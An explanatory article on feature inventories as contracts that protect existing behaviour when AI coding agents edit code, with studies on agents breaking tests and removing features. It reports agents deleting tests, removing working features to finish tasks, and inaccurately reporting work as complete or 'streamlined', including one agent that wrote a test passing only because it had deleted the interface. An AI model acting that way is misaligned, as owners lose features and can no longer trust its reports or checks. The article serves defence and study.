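# Feature inventories and capability manifests as contracts for AI coding agents' edits

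## What a feature inventory is and the problem it addresses

A feature inventory, or capability manifest, is a list of what a program does and must keep doing, stored with the program's code. Each entry covers one feature, flag or behaviour that a person or a script can check separately. After an edit, every entry must still work unless the edit explicitly marks it as removed.

Such a list would be useful whoever did the editing, but the present interest in it comes from coding agents, AI systems that carry out whole programming tasks. A coding agent reads the code, edits files, runs commands and examines the results, repeating these steps until it treats the task as complete. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 128,018 active GitHub projects, between 22% and 29% of which showed traces of coding agents as of February 2026. Someone who delegates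 work to an agent still has to find out whether the program does everything it did before the edits.

### A small program and a small edit

Suppose someone maintains a backup program that users run by typing commands. Users can add flags, which are options that change what a command does. When the program finishes, it returns a number, called an exit code, to the operating system. Other software can read this code, and zero conventionally means success. The program's inventory has six entries.

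| Entry | What must keep working |
|---|---|
| `run` | Makes a backup of the chosen folder |
| `restore` | Brings files back from a backup |
| `list` | Shows which backups exist |
| `--dry-run` | Shows what a backup would copy, without copying anything |
| `--exclude` | Leaves out files that match a pattern |
| Exit code 2 | Signals that the program skipped some files |

The owner asks a coding agent to tidy the option parsing, the code that works out which command and flags the user typed. The agent replaces long, repetitive code with a compact table of options. The table has a row for `--exclude` but none for `--dry-run`. The agent also deletes the test for `--dry-run`.

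An agent's edits are checked before they become part of the program. Version-control software compares the old files with the new ones and produces a diff, the record of lines added and removed. The agent then opens a pull request, submitting the diff with a written description so that it can be merged into the base branch, the accepted version of the code. A reviewer, usually a person, reads the diff while the project's server runs automatic merge checks, which the pull request must pass before anyone can merge it.

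A typical merge check runs the test suite, which is the program's whole collection of tests. A test is a short piece of code that runs the program and compares what happens with what should happen. The test for `--dry-run` might create a folder of three files, start a backup with the flag on, and fail if any file is copied to the destination. A regression test is one that passed before a change and must still pass after it.

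### Why nobody notices

The reviewer of the tidy-up can see every deleted line, but the diff contains no statement that users can no longer preview a backup. Reviewers expect to see deleted lines in a tidy-up. The old code for `--exclude` was deleted too, but new code replaced it. To spot the loss, the reviewer has to match each old option with its replacement and notice that one option has none.

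In *Breaking the Alphabet*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) surveyed 1,355 developers about reviewing changes that span several files. Of these, 37.7% found it difficult to judge a change's overall impact, and 21.8% had trouble checking that a change was complete. The completeness complaints covered missing logic, absent tests and files that should have changed but had not, so the 21.8% figure doesn't measure how often reviewers overlook a dropped feature. Review tools may add to the difficulty, because most list files alphabetically, which often separates a piece of code from its test. Rahman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 106 developers were 64% less likely to find a defect in the last file than in the first. A deleted test in a folder named "tests" will tend to appear late in an alphabetical list. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that traditional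 review systems do not show how a change might affect the running program, so reviewers must rely on intuition and incomplete knowledge.

The merge check doesn't help either. If the agent deletes one of forty tests, the remaining thirty-nine run and pass. The test for `--dry-run` would have failed and blocked the merge if the agent had left it alone. The protection therefore depends on the agent keeping the test that is supposed to check its work.

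Forbidding agents to delete tests would be too blunt, because deleting a test is often correct. Milanese and colleagues cite a 2012 study of six Java programs by Pinto and colleagues, who found that when tests failed after a change, developers deleted them more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test no longer existed. If the owner had wanted `--dry-run` removed, a correct diff could have been identical to the careless one. Developers also delete tests without agents. In the 114,134 merged pull requests that Milanese and colleagues compared, those with agent involvement deleted tests less often than those without, with odds about half to three quarters as high.

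A feature may also never have had a test. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, counted the tests an agent had written for an app whose core action was submitting a post. The counts add up to 140, including 33 for "tour crews" and 4 for badges. None tested submitting a post, although the project's instructions asked, in bold, for a test of every new user-facing behaviour. All 140 tests could pass while submitting a post was broken, as long as the side features still worked.

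### Reports from users, and one experiment

The backup program is invented, but a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported a very similar case in June 2026. According to the forum post *AI replaces entire file instead of editing it*, the agent had to add some shortcuts to a Makefile, a file that collects a project's common commands under short names. Instead, it replaced the whole file, cutting it from about 110 lines to about 31. This removed the shortcuts for building, testing and deploying the software, along with several others that people were using. The agent wrote that it had "streamlined" the commands and removed deprecated ones. The deletion was easy to miss in review because the commit, a saved batch of changes, touched about 62 files. This is one user's account, and the cause is not known. Cursor's staff asked for data to investigate, but the user declined.

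The complaint *Google AI Studio’s Build mode seems to be behaving incorrectly* describes a similar failure. The user asked the tool to clean up a file of about 1,600 lines without changing its behaviour. The tool returned 400 to 500 lines, with existing features missing, and reported the task as completed.

Complaints of this kind can't show how common the problem is, but in a controlled experiment, agents did remove features to finish a task. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted rule violations in 25 pull requests and asked agents to review the changes and fix any problems. Agents often removed the violation by deleting a file that the pull request had added, which also removed the new feature. The largest model, working alone, did this in 44 of 125 runs. A score based only on whether the violation is gone would count those runs as successes. However, the features were brand new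 and the agents couldn't compile the code or run tests, so the result applies only partly to a flag that people have used for years.

Some evidence points the other way. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared patches (sets of edits) by five leading models with human developers' patches for the same problems. On the 197 tasks that all five models solved, the models left in place an average of 28% to 35% of what the developers had deleted per task. This suggests that models generally delete too little. Even when given the exact lines to delete, one of the strongest models failed 19.5% of a set of deletion tasks, this time mostly because it deleted beyond those lines or added code.

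These findings are compatible, because an agent may leave dead code in one place and remove a working flag in another, and the test suite can miss both. When Ebrahimi and colleagues added checks for removal to 34 tasks, the share of attempts that passed fell from 63.2% to 41.9%.

### Why comparing old and new behaviour is not enough

One could compare the program before and after the edit instead of using a list. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) gives a usable definition of a behavioural difference. When the same test is run on both versions, there is a difference if the outputs differ, if only one version stops with an error, or if both stop with different types of error. The loss of `--dry-run` meets this definition because the old program prints a list of files and the new one reports an unknown option.

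Most code changes are meant to alter behaviour, so a check that detects differences is not much use until someone can tell the intended ones from the accidental ones. Hu and colleagues built a tool that writes its own tests for the altered code, and it exposed behavioural differences in 78.2% of 463 pull requests. A related tool, Testora, infers the intended change from the pull request's description, which works when the description accurately reflects what the owner wanted. In the Cursor case, the agent had written that the missing commands were deprecated, so a checker that relied on that description would have found nothing wrong.

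A feature inventory is a record of what the program must keep doing. It has to exist before the agent edits the code and come from a source other than the agent's account of the edit.

### The rule at work

Someone, or more likely a script, checks the edited program against the six-entry inventory from the base branch. Five entries work, but `--dry-run` does not, and nothing marks it as removed. This is an undeclared removal, so the pull request fails. This sketch simplifies the exact acceptance conditions.

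The agent can now restore the flag or propose a declared removal, which marks the entry as removed and gives a reason, such as that `list` now does the same job. The rule makes the removal visible to the owner, who can then reject it. Features can still be removed, because forbidding that would stop the program from changing.

The rule protects only listed features. If the backup program also has a `--verbose` flag that isn't listed, the agent can drop that flag without breaking the rule.

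Entries describe behaviour rather than code. According to OpenSpec's *Concepts*, the guide to a system for writing specifications that people and agents share, a detail probably does not belong in the specification if the implementation can change without any externally visible change. By that test, the agent asked to tidy the code may rename every function in the option parser, or switch to a different parsing library, without any entry needing to change.

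### In what sense it is a contract

OpenSpec calls a specification a "behavior contract", and the term also fits a feature inventory. Many projects already have a page that describes their features, and if an edit makes the page untrue, people usually correct the page eventually. An inventory entry, by contrast, states what the program must do, so an edit that stops the program from doing it is wrong until someone agrees otherwise.

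An inventory entry is useful only if people can check whether it is true. For example, "`restore` recreates every file in the chosen backup with identical contents" works as an entry because anyone can run the command and compare the files, while "Restoring is reliable" is too vague to check.

The terms must also stay the same unless the parties agree to change them. If an agent could delete the `--dry-run` line unnoticed while tidying, the contract would not bind it. The owner therefore has to see and accept any change to the terms.

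The list's short length matters here because the owner can read six lines of plain language in a few seconds. A removal appears as a change to one of those lines, in a file that every reviewer knows to open, whereas finding the same fact in the diff may mean reading dozens of files. Larger programs need longer lists, but these may still be manageable. SkillsMP's *extract-features*, a set of instructions that a coding agent follows to draw up a "Feature Inventory", aims for 30 to 150 rows for a typical mid-sized application. OpenSpec keeps the description of current behaviour separate from proposed changes and labels each change as added, modified or removed, so that reviewers can concentrate on what is different.

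An inventory lists what the software does, not what the agent may do. The word "manifest" sometimes refers to an agent's permissions instead. AgentGuard's manifests list the tools an agent may and may not use, and *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* proposes a file stating what agents may do on a website.

### Features to keep and features still to build

Developers who work with agents also write lists of features that do not exist yet, which can look like inventories of existing ones. The best-known example is probably in Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a post from November 2025. (A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and files to work with.) Anthropic had an agent list more than 200 features for a copy of its own chat website. One entry reads "New chat button creates a fresh conversation" and is followed by the steps for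 checking it. Every entry was initially marked as failing. The list was meant to stop agents from trying to build the whole site at once, or from declaring it finished when it was only half-built.

Anthropic also uses the word "contract" in a later post on harness design. In a "sprint contract", one agent that writes code and another that evaluates it agree on what will count as finished for one piece of work before coding starts. One such contract had 27 criteria for a single part of a game-making program.

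Unlike a build list, an inventory starts with every entry true, as all six entries of the backup program are on the first day. The list is never finished, because it is meant to keep those entries true through every later edit. A build list can become an inventory if the team keeps it after the last feature works and continues to check it. Bernstein's *Feature contract*, the documentation of a tool for running coding agents, describes a list between the two. Its entries are features to build, but the tool runs the checks repeatedly, and an entry returns to failing if its check stops passing.

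Feature models are an older technique related to the inventory. Bengtsson and Hultin (2026), in a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, describe them as an established way to get an overview of the features in a codebase, and note that they need constant maintenance. The instructions on SkillsMP avoid that maintenance by producing a one-off scan, meant as a "what we must preserve" specification for a team about to rewrite a program from scratch. A one-off scan may be enough for a single rewrite, but it is not enough for a program that agents edit every week. If the owner of the backup program made the list in March and added an `--encrypt` flag in April, an agent could delete the flag in May and every entry in the list would still pass.

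## How often coding agents break or drop existing behaviour

No published study seems to have counted how often coding agents drop a listed feature without marking it as removed. Researchers have counted related events, such as deleted functions, changed function parameters, and tests that pass before an edit and fail after it. The reported rates range from about 2.5% to more than 40%, partly because some are per edit and others cover twenty edits in a row.

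### Breaking changes in real pull requests

*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared breaking changes in 7,191 pull requests by agents and 1,402 by people, all from Python projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub. A breaking change can cause failures for code or users that rely on the old behaviour.

Ferdous and colleagues first set aside test files, examples and pull requests that changed only documentation or tests. That left 60,324 file patches, each covering what one commit did to one file. Their detector works from the diff alone. For each altered block, it rebuilds the code before and after the change and parses both versions into syntax trees, structured descriptions of the functions, classes and parameters. It then compares the two trees using 17 patterns of change that tend to break other people's code.

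The detector found potential breaking changes in 3.45% of the agents' file patches and 7.40% of the human ones. It flagged 11.3% of the agents' pull requests and 21.18% of the human ones, but the rate per file patch is the fairer comparison because the human pull requests were much larger, with about 36 file patches each against 5 for the agents. The results vary with the type of task.

| Type of task | Agents | People |
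|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, which is what the owner of the backup program asked for. Agents did worse than people at refactoring, so the table gives some support for keeping an inventory.

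Two of the researchers independently checked 94 of the 3,538 detections. One confirmed 90 of them (95.7%) and the other 88 (93.6%), so the detector raises few false alarms. The researchers did not check a sample of the patches in which it found nothing, so its miss rate is unknown. It would probably miss the loss of `--dry-run`, because deleting a row from a table of options removes no function and changes no parameter.

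The detector also counts deliberate changes, such as renaming a function and announcing it to users, the same as accidental ones. It gives equal weight to changes in functions that nobody uses. People may have the higher overall rate only because they take on more planned redesigns.

Ferdous and colleagues also report that confidence scores barely predicted breakage. Nearly all the agents' pull requests had scores of 8, 9 or 10, and the rates of breaking changes at those scores were 3.94%, 3.96% and 3.16%. The paper does not explain how the scores were produced, so this result deserves little weight.

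### Functions that disappear within days

Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, used the same collection of pull requests to measure how long newly added functions and classes lasted. They searched TypeScript, Python and Go diffs for the keywords that introduce a function or class, then looked for later commits that removed the added code. Later commits removed 7.33% of the 7,338 functions and classes that agents added, compared with 4.10% of the 8,089 that people added. Among those removed, the median lifetime was 3 days for the agents' code and 34 days for the human code.

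Pham and Ghaleb suggest that agents do more work on documentation and tests, where code changes quickly. In one example, a documentation pull request added a function that was removed two days later. They did not compare removal rates within one type of task, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

This is weak evidence for an inventory, because the count covers removals by anyone for any reason, and a good rewrite can remove a function while its feature still works. It does suggest that an entry tied to a function's name would quickly go out of date in agent-written code. The agents' pull requests in this collection date from December 2024 to July 2025, so both studies describe agents that are now well over a year old.

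### Old tests that stop passing

Other researchers give agents a task and then rerun the tests that passed beforehand. In *TensorBench* (2026), which uses a framework for numerical computing, between 16.1% and 36.7% of agents' patches broke at least one existing test, depending on the agent. Claude 4.7 had the lowest rate, at 16.1%, compared with 27.1% for Claude 4.6. Among OpenAI's Codex agents, version 5.4 broke tests more often than 5.3 or 5.5, although each version solved more tasks than the last.

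Counting broken tests instead of patches gives more weight to large failures. In *TDAD* (2026), agents working on 100 tasks broke 562 tests, or 6.08% of those that had passed. In three cases, every old test failed. A program in that state probably doesn't start, and its owner will notice at once. An unnoticed loss of one flag might break only one test, so it barely affects the total.

Losses in clean-up tasks look more like the one in the backup program. The agents in *RepoClean* (2026) had to remove obsolete code, and all seven models broke test files that had passed before, in 115 runs altogether. In one run, the model Kimi deleted an interface that the program still needed, then wrote a test that passed because the interface was gone.

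### Small risks over many edits

These rates are for single edits, but a program that agents edit every week goes through many. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. An agent handles the requests in order, each in a new conversation, building on the code it has already written. After each request, the researchers run tests for the new request, all the earlier requests and the original program. The agent never sees the tests for the requests or learns the results.

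Ten models each made a first attempt at every chain, which gave 55,545 graded requests. In 1,403 of them, or about 2.5%, the agent broke a test that had been passing. At least one such break occurred in 35% of chains, compared with the about 40% expected if every request carried that risk independently.

Newer models broke things less often. Averaged over eight attempts per chain, the share of attempts that broke something was 42.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 (released in May 2026), 28.1% for Opus 5, and 22.9% for Opus 5.5 (released in September). If the trend continues, there will be fewer losses for an inventory to catch.

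In 38.5% of the chains that failed, the first failure broke only older behaviour while the new request worked. Someone who tried out just the new feature would have accepted the change. Only 27% of the tests that failed at any point in a chain ever passed again.

Which tests broke is the most useful detail for judging an inventory. Cuadron and Gupta classified 1,251 cases in which an old test failed. In 1,111 of them, the agent had broken a hidden test from an earlier request, and in 126 it had broken only tests from the original project, which it could read and run. Most of the breakage was therefore in behaviour without a visible test. This is probably partly because successive requests often touch the same code, but it would also be expected if agents protect the behaviour they can find evidence of.

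A case from the command-line library cleo fits this explanation closely. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels placed above a function, here to turn it into a command. Two of them also had to work when used alone. Request 9 asked for all three to work together on one function. GPT-5.6 searched the project's history for older expectations, found that its own previous commit had introduced the decorators, and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote them so that the two required to work alone no longer did. All 41 visible tests for that part of the library passed, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed.

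The agent had looked for a record of what to keep, but the project didn't have one. An inventory entry would have provided that record, though the agent might still have ignored it. Five of the other nine models completed request 9 on their first attempt without one, so an inventory isn't the only remedy.

### Features that never worked

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) seem at first to contradict this in *FEATUREARC*, which found that agents rarely break old behaviour. They took 73 features from real projects and had ten agents build each one in 2 to 10 stages, following the order in which developers had extended it. Each agent kept a single conversation throughout and was never told whether a stage had worked. Agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs, but the whole feature passed its final check in only 28.5%. Yet among the runs in which the finished feature worked, only 3.3% had broken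 something the program did before.

Both figures can be true because they have different denominators. Ten agents each attempted 73 features, making 730 runs, and about 208 of these passed the final check, which covers both the new feature and the old behaviour. The 3.3% is a share of only the roughly 215 runs in which the new feature worked, so it represents about 7 runs that broke old behaviour. It excludes the other 515 or so runs, in which the new feature never fully worked.

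Most of those runs went wrong early. In 36.2% of all runs, the agent failed the first stage and never recovered, and in another 20.7% the first failure came at the second stage. Agents then built on the faulty code, and delivered the next stage's new behaviour in 22.6% of cases after a failed stage, compared with 70.2% after a successful one. Most of the fall from 62.7% to 28.5% therefore comes from new features that never worked. This is the strongest evidence that an inventory of existing features addresses the smaller problem, because it can't detect those failures.

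Old behaviour broke more often than the 3.3% suggests. Across all 730 runs, 11.1% (about 81) failed the tests of what the program did before. In about 74 of these, the new feature was faulty too. An owner who had the researchers' hidden tests would reject such a change for the faulty new feature alone, but an owner who relied on the agent's own tests might accept it and end up with a broken old feature as well.

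The rates also depend on what counts as "old" behaviour. Wang and colleagues' 3.3% excludes the earlier stages of the new feature, whereas Cuadron and Gupta count everything that passed before the latest request. In 7.3% of Wang and colleagues' runs where every stage had delivered its new behaviour, the feature as a whole failed its tests at the end. Their tasks were also much shorter, with 3.6 stages on average instead of 20, which left fewer chances to break anything.

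### Maintenance on agents' own code

An agent that inherits faulty code may fail because of the faults or because agents' code is harder to work with in general. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations. They built 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. Agents did the second and third tasks twice, once from the human developers' code and once from their own. Five agent systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

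Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when working on their own earlier code than on the developers' code. When the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, the gap grew to 14.0 points (19.6% against 33.6%). The agents' own code was already failing some of those earlier tests in 68% of cases. Where it passed them all, agents did about as well as on the developers' code, so the gap came from the existing faults rather than from the way agents write code.

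A test also counts as failing if the agent never solved the task it belongs to, so the 68% is not a rate of lost features. In 28% of these cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task.

The runs that started from the developers' code give a clearer figure, because all the earlier tests passed at the start. Averaged across the ten combinations, agents solved 45.6% of the new tasks, but only 33.6% with the earlier tests still passing. So in about 12% of tasks, or about a quarter of those they solved, agents solved the new task but broke something that one of the previous two tasks had established.

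The comparable figure from Cuadron and Gupta is about 2%. The two studies used different models, and instruction length may explain part of the gap. A typical instruction in Pan and colleagues' tasks had 24 words, while those in Cuadron and Gupta's chains averaged roughly 600. Real requests to agents are often short too. An agent asked in one line to tidy the option parsing has to work out for itself what must stay the same, which an inventory would list.

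Results were much worse in *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which had 20 models develop Python projects over as many as 20 rounds. In each round, one agent studied the failing tests and wrote requirements, and another changed the code. Most models got through fewer than a quarter of the 100 tasks without ever breaking a passing test, and only two, both Claude Opus models, managed more than half. However, the instructions prohibited both agents from running any tests. Agents normally do run them, as they did before 97% of submissions in Cuadron and Gupta's chains, so these results are weak evidence of how often an agent breaks things in ordinary use.

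### What a direct count would need

Every rate based on tests is limited as evidence for an inventory, because an ordinary merge check would catch the same breakage without one, unless the test is missing or the agent has deleted or rewritten it. Studies with hidden tests come closer to these exceptions, because the agent can't see the test that would expose its mistake, but they still cover only behaviour that someone thought to test. Cuadron and Gupta did not measure damage to untested behaviour, and they expect the true share of such failures to be higher than the share they report.

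The number of broken tests also doesn't measure how many features were lost. One feature may have forty tests or none, and a test can fail because an error message changed while the feature still works. None of these researchers checked whether the agent had announced each breakage, so their counts don't distinguish declared removals from undeclared ones.

Wynter came closest to counting lost features, by checking whether each pull request's new feature survived after an agent had reviewed and repaired it. The largest model removed the feature in 44 of 125 runs, the medium model in 31 and the smallest in 13. The largest model also removed it in 5 of 25 runs on pull requests with no faults. When a checker flagged to the agents that a newly added file was missing, removals on the faulty pull requests fell to 0 for the largest model, 2 for the medium and 7 for the smallest.

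That drop is the best evidence so far that making removals visible changes what agents do, although Wynter's company sells the checker. The check missed some removals because it looked only for deleted or emptied files. Across all the workflows, 21 Python repairs kept the file but removed the behaviour that the pull request had added, such as code that validated input.

To count undeclared removals directly, researchers would have to list a mature program's features before giving agents ordinary tasks such as refactoring. They would then have to test every listed feature after each edit and compare the lost features with those the agents had marked as removed.

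## What each entry records

The backup program's inventory has only two columns so far, a name and a behaviour. That is enough for an owner to skim. But a script can't work out from it how to check `--dry-run`, and an agent that wants to remove the flag has nowhere to record the removal. A fuller entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "BK-04",
  "kind": "flag",
  "behaviour": "run --dry-run prints the path of every file that a backup would copy, one per line, and copies nothing",
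  "check": [
    "Create a folder with three files, and an empty destination",
    "Run a backup of the folder with --dry-run",
    "Confirm that the output is exactly the three paths",
    "Confirm that the destination is still empty"
  ],
  "status": "active",
  "changes_approved_by": "owner",
  "removed_on": null,
  "removal_reason": null
}
```

The format is JSON, which stores data as named fields that both people and programs can read. The word `null` marks an empty field. Inventories don't seem to have a standard set of fields, so a project can choose its own field names.

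### Field by field

The identifier, `BK-04`, lets a script match an entry with its earlier version. If the owner renames the flag to `--preview` but the identifier stays the same, the script reports one changed entry instead of a missing entry and a new one. A new feature should not reuse a removed entry's identifier, because old references would then point to the wrong feature.

The behaviour field describes what a user or another program can observe. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes a program for making video games, built by a single agent, that looked finished at first. In play mode, the characters appeared but did not respond to any input. The entry "play mode displays the characters" would have missed this fault because it was true, but "the arrow keys move the player's character" would have exposed it.

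A check needs a starting situation, an action and an expected result. It should also use the program the way its users do. In its work on long-running agents, Anthropic found that Claude would test its changes with unit tests or requests to the server but not notice that a feature didn't work end to end. Claude did much better when told to operate the website through a browser.

The checker can't perceive some results. Claude's browser tools could not see the browser's built-in alert boxes, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, describe a music program that an agent tested by setting the tempo and laying down a melody. The controls worked, but people found the music poor, and the agent couldn't hear it. An entry about sound quality would therefore have to name a person as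 the checker. The backup program is easier to check because a script can compare files and read exit codes.

The status field in this example records the owner's decision about the feature, which is `active` while the owner wants it and `removed` afterwards. A sample file in Anthropic's documentation for developers instead marks each test as passing, failing or not started. That suits a project under construction, but a stored "passing" is only as recent as the last update. In an inventory, it is safer to run the check each time and keep the result out of the file. The file then changes only when someone adds, rewords or removes a promise, so every change is worth reviewing.

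The next field names the person who must approve changes to the entry. In a larger project, a different team might approve changes for each part of the program. Naming an owner in the file doesn't stop an agent from editing it, so the project has to enforce the approval rule by other means.

The last two fields stay empty until someone removes the feature. If the owner agrees to drop `--dry-run`, the status changes to `removed` and the date and reason are filled in, with a reason such as "`list` now shows the files waiting for backup". The entry stays in the file so that someone reading the inventory a year later can tell whether the flag was removed deliberately or by accident. Without the entry, an agent that found an old script using `--dry-run` might rebuild the flag.

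### The feature list in Anthropic's harness

Anthropic's list of more than 200 features, from November 2025, has a simpler structure. Each item has a category, a description, a series of steps and a field called `passes`. The item for the button that starts a new chat has the category "functional" and five steps. The agent opens the main page, clicks the button, and then checks that a new conversation exists, that the chat area shows its welcome state, and that the conversation appears in the sidebar.

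The list also carries information between sessions, because each session starts with no memory of earlier ones. An agent reads the list, picks the most important unfinished feature, builds it and tests it. If the feature works, the agent changes `passes` from `false` to `true`.

Anthropic used strongly worded instructions to tell the agents to change nothing in the file except `passes`. For lists of tests, its documentation suggests a similar reminder that it is "unacceptable to remove or edit tests" because functionality could end up missing or faulty. Such instructions work only if the agent follows them.

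After some experiments, Anthropic chose JSON over Markdown because the model was less likely to change or overwrite a JSON file inappropriately. Anthropic gave no figures for the size of this effect. Prabaker and Wilson, who work at Anthropic, give the same reason but point out that the format doesn't prevent destructive edits.

Another advantage of JSON is that a script can compare two versions of an inventory field by field. Markdown is more pleasant to read, and OpenSpec uses it for its specifications.

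This list of features to build would need some changes to serve as an inventory. Its items have no identifiers, so a script could report a reworded description as a removal. The value `false` can mean either that nobody has built the feature yet or that it has broken since it was built. An inventory needs to distinguish these cases because only a broken feature breaches the contract.

The rule about `passes` also leaves an agent no way to propose removing a feature. That makes sense while the agent is building what the user asked for, but a program in use sometimes needs features removed.

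Finally, an item could stay marked as passing after a later edit broke it. Anthropic had each session begin with a test of basic functions, such as sending a message and receiving a reply. This test would catch a broken chat window, but probably not the loss of a minor feature built twenty sessions earlier.

### How much one entry should cover

"Backups work" is too broad to be a useful entry. After the careless tidy-up, `run` still made backups, so the entry would have seemed true even though `--dry-run` was gone. If the entry did fail, the owner wouldn't know which part of the program to look at. Similarly, Prabaker and Wilson noticed that when one agent reviewed another's work, broad criteria tended to produce broad complaints, whereas a precise criterion that failed showed the other agent what to fix.

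The entry "`parse_dry_run()` returns true when the flag is present" is too narrow because it describes an internal function. If an agent replaced the function but kept the flag working, the entry would still fail. The owner would have to approve many removals that no user could notice, and would probably stop reading them.

The entry for `--dry-run` above is about the right size. One way to judge an entry's size is to ask whether the owner might sensibly remove that behaviour alone. Printing the paths and copying nothing belong in one entry, since a preview that does only one of them is useless. `--exclude` might need two entries if it accepts patterns both on the command line and from a file, because the owner could remove either one alone.

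Anthropic's game-making program had descriptions at two levels of detail. A planning agent expanded a one-sentence request into a specification with 16 features, and Anthropic divided the work into ten stages. The 27 criteria mentioned earlier were all for one stage, the level editor. An inventory could use both levels, with features as entries and detailed criteria as steps in their checks. The owner would then have 16 lines to read instead of hundreds. But a deleted step is harder to notice than a deleted entry, so anything users would miss on its own should have its own entry.

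Too much detail can also cause harm. Anthropic kept the specification general because an early technical mistake could spread errors through everything built on it. Prabaker and Wilson report that the earlier list of hundreds of features could force later sessions to implement mistaken design decisions. An inventory has less of this problem because it describes features that already exist, but it can make incidental behavior mandatory. If someone records that `list` prints the month before the day merely because it does so now, every later agent has to preserve that order.

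Inventory entries need to stay small even when models can do more work at once, because an entry's size depends on what users could lose. Anthropic no longer had to split a building project into stages with Claude Opus 4.6, which could stay on course without them, but that didn't change what users could lose.

### Kinds of entry

Most entries fall into one of six kinds. Some of the examples below are new features, added to the backup program for illustration.

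| Kind | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Command or flag | What it does | `restore` recreates every file in the chosen backup |
| Interface function | Its name, what it accepts and what it returns | `create_backup(folder)` returns the number of files copied |
| Setting | Its effect, and its value if the user never sets it | `keep` is the number of old backups to retain, normally 10 |
| Feature flag | What happens when it is on and when it is off | `fast_scan`, normally off, skips files with an unchanged date |
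| Error behaviour | What triggers the error, and what the user or calling program receives | Exit code 2 means that the program skipped some files |
| Output format | The parts that other programs read | `list` prints one backup per line, starting with the date |

An interface function is one that other people's code calls. Its name belongs in the entry because renaming the function would break that code, whereas nobody outside the project uses an internal function's name.

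A changed default is easy to miss because the setting still works. Suppose an agent changes the default for `keep` from 10 to 3. A test that sets `keep` to 5 and counts the backups still passes, but a user who never changed the setting loses seven old backups the next time the program cleans up.

A feature flag is a switch that developers use to turn a feature on or off, often so that a few users can try it first. It is different from a command-line flag, which the user types after a command. The entry has to cover both settings, because if the tests run only with `fast_scan` off, an agent can break the fast scan without any test failing.

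Other software depends on error behaviour and output formats more than people do. Suppose the backup program still prints "3 files skipped" but now returns exit code 0 instead of 2. A person reading the screen can still see that files were skipped, but a nightly backup script that checks only the exit code will record the incomplete backup as complete.

### What any list leaves out

People will rely on behaviour that isn't in the inventory, however carefully the owner writes it. Programmers call this Hyrum's law, after the software engineer Hyrum Wright. It holds that once an interface has enough users, every observable behaviour will have somebody depending on it, whatever its makers promised. For example, one user of the backup program may have a script that extracts the number from "Backup finished: 212 files", and another user's script may assume that `list` always puts the newest backup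 first. An agent that rewords the message or reverses the order breaks one of those scripts, even though every entry in the inventory remains true.

Listing every behaviour is unrealistic because the inventory would have to include the wording of each message, the order of each list and the time each command takes, and almost any edit would then count as a removal. The owner has to decide which behaviours to protect and accept that other changes may still annoy someone. This problem is smaller for programs with few users.

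Research on agents' code offers some help in choosing what to record. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) emptied functions in real projects, leaving only the names and parameters, and had agents rewrite the contents from a description. They kept only the versions that passed all the tests of existing behaviour, and an AI model compared each with the human original and put it into one of ten categories. Three are for versions with the same observable behaviour, one is for unnecessary edits elsewhere, and one is for unfinished work. The other five are for differences that a user or another program could notice. The examples here apply those five to the backup program.

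| Category | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input gating | The code adds or drops a check that stops some inputs | `restore` refuses backups from another computer, which it used to accept |
| Silent fallback | The code substitutes a value instead of failing | Given an unknown backup name, `restore` uses the latest backup |
| Error handling | The code raises, catches or passes on errors differently | A full disk produces a general error instead of the specific one |
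| Return shape | The result has a different type or structure | With no files to copy, `create_backup` returns nothing instead of 0 |
| External effects | The code writes, prints or changes something different | `run` leaves a log file in the user's folder |

The researchers then tested whether these differences affected later work. They gave an agent a further task on the same code, starting once from the human version and once from the agent-written version. In 454 cases only one of the two attempts succeeded, and in 64.3% of those the successful attempt started from the human version.

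Patel and colleagues analysed 405 of these cases to see what predicted the outcome. When the agent's version had a difference in one of the first three categories, which concern input checks and errors, the odds that the successful attempt was the one based on human code were 1.83 times as high. The complexity and length of the agent's version did not predict the outcome.

These differences explain only some of the failures. The researchers examined 262 cases in which only the attempt based on human code succeeded and the agent's version differed in more than style. A second AI assessment traced the failing test to that difference in 54 cases (20.6%). Most of the rest failed for reasons the researchers didn't identify.

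The experiment may overstate the risk in ordinary refactoring. The agents had to rebuild each function from a description, whereas an agent refactoring existing code can read the original and copy its error handling. Two of the four models, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are also more than a year old.

Even so, all these versions had passed the existing tests, so such differences can get through a normal merge check. An inventory that describes only successful runs would miss them too. The owner can't list every error, but can add the ones that would do real damage. For `restore`, a short extra entry would cover the worst example in the table: given an unknown backup name, the command stops with an error and writes no files.

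## Inventories generated from the code

No tool can work out from the code alone that `restore` ought to refuse an unknown backup name, so a person has to write that entry. But the code does contain the exact names of its interface functions. Developers of libraries, which are collections of code for other programs to call, use tools that extract these names and store them in a text file beside the code. This snapshot file is an established form of feature inventory that was in use well before coding agents existed.

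### How a snapshot file works

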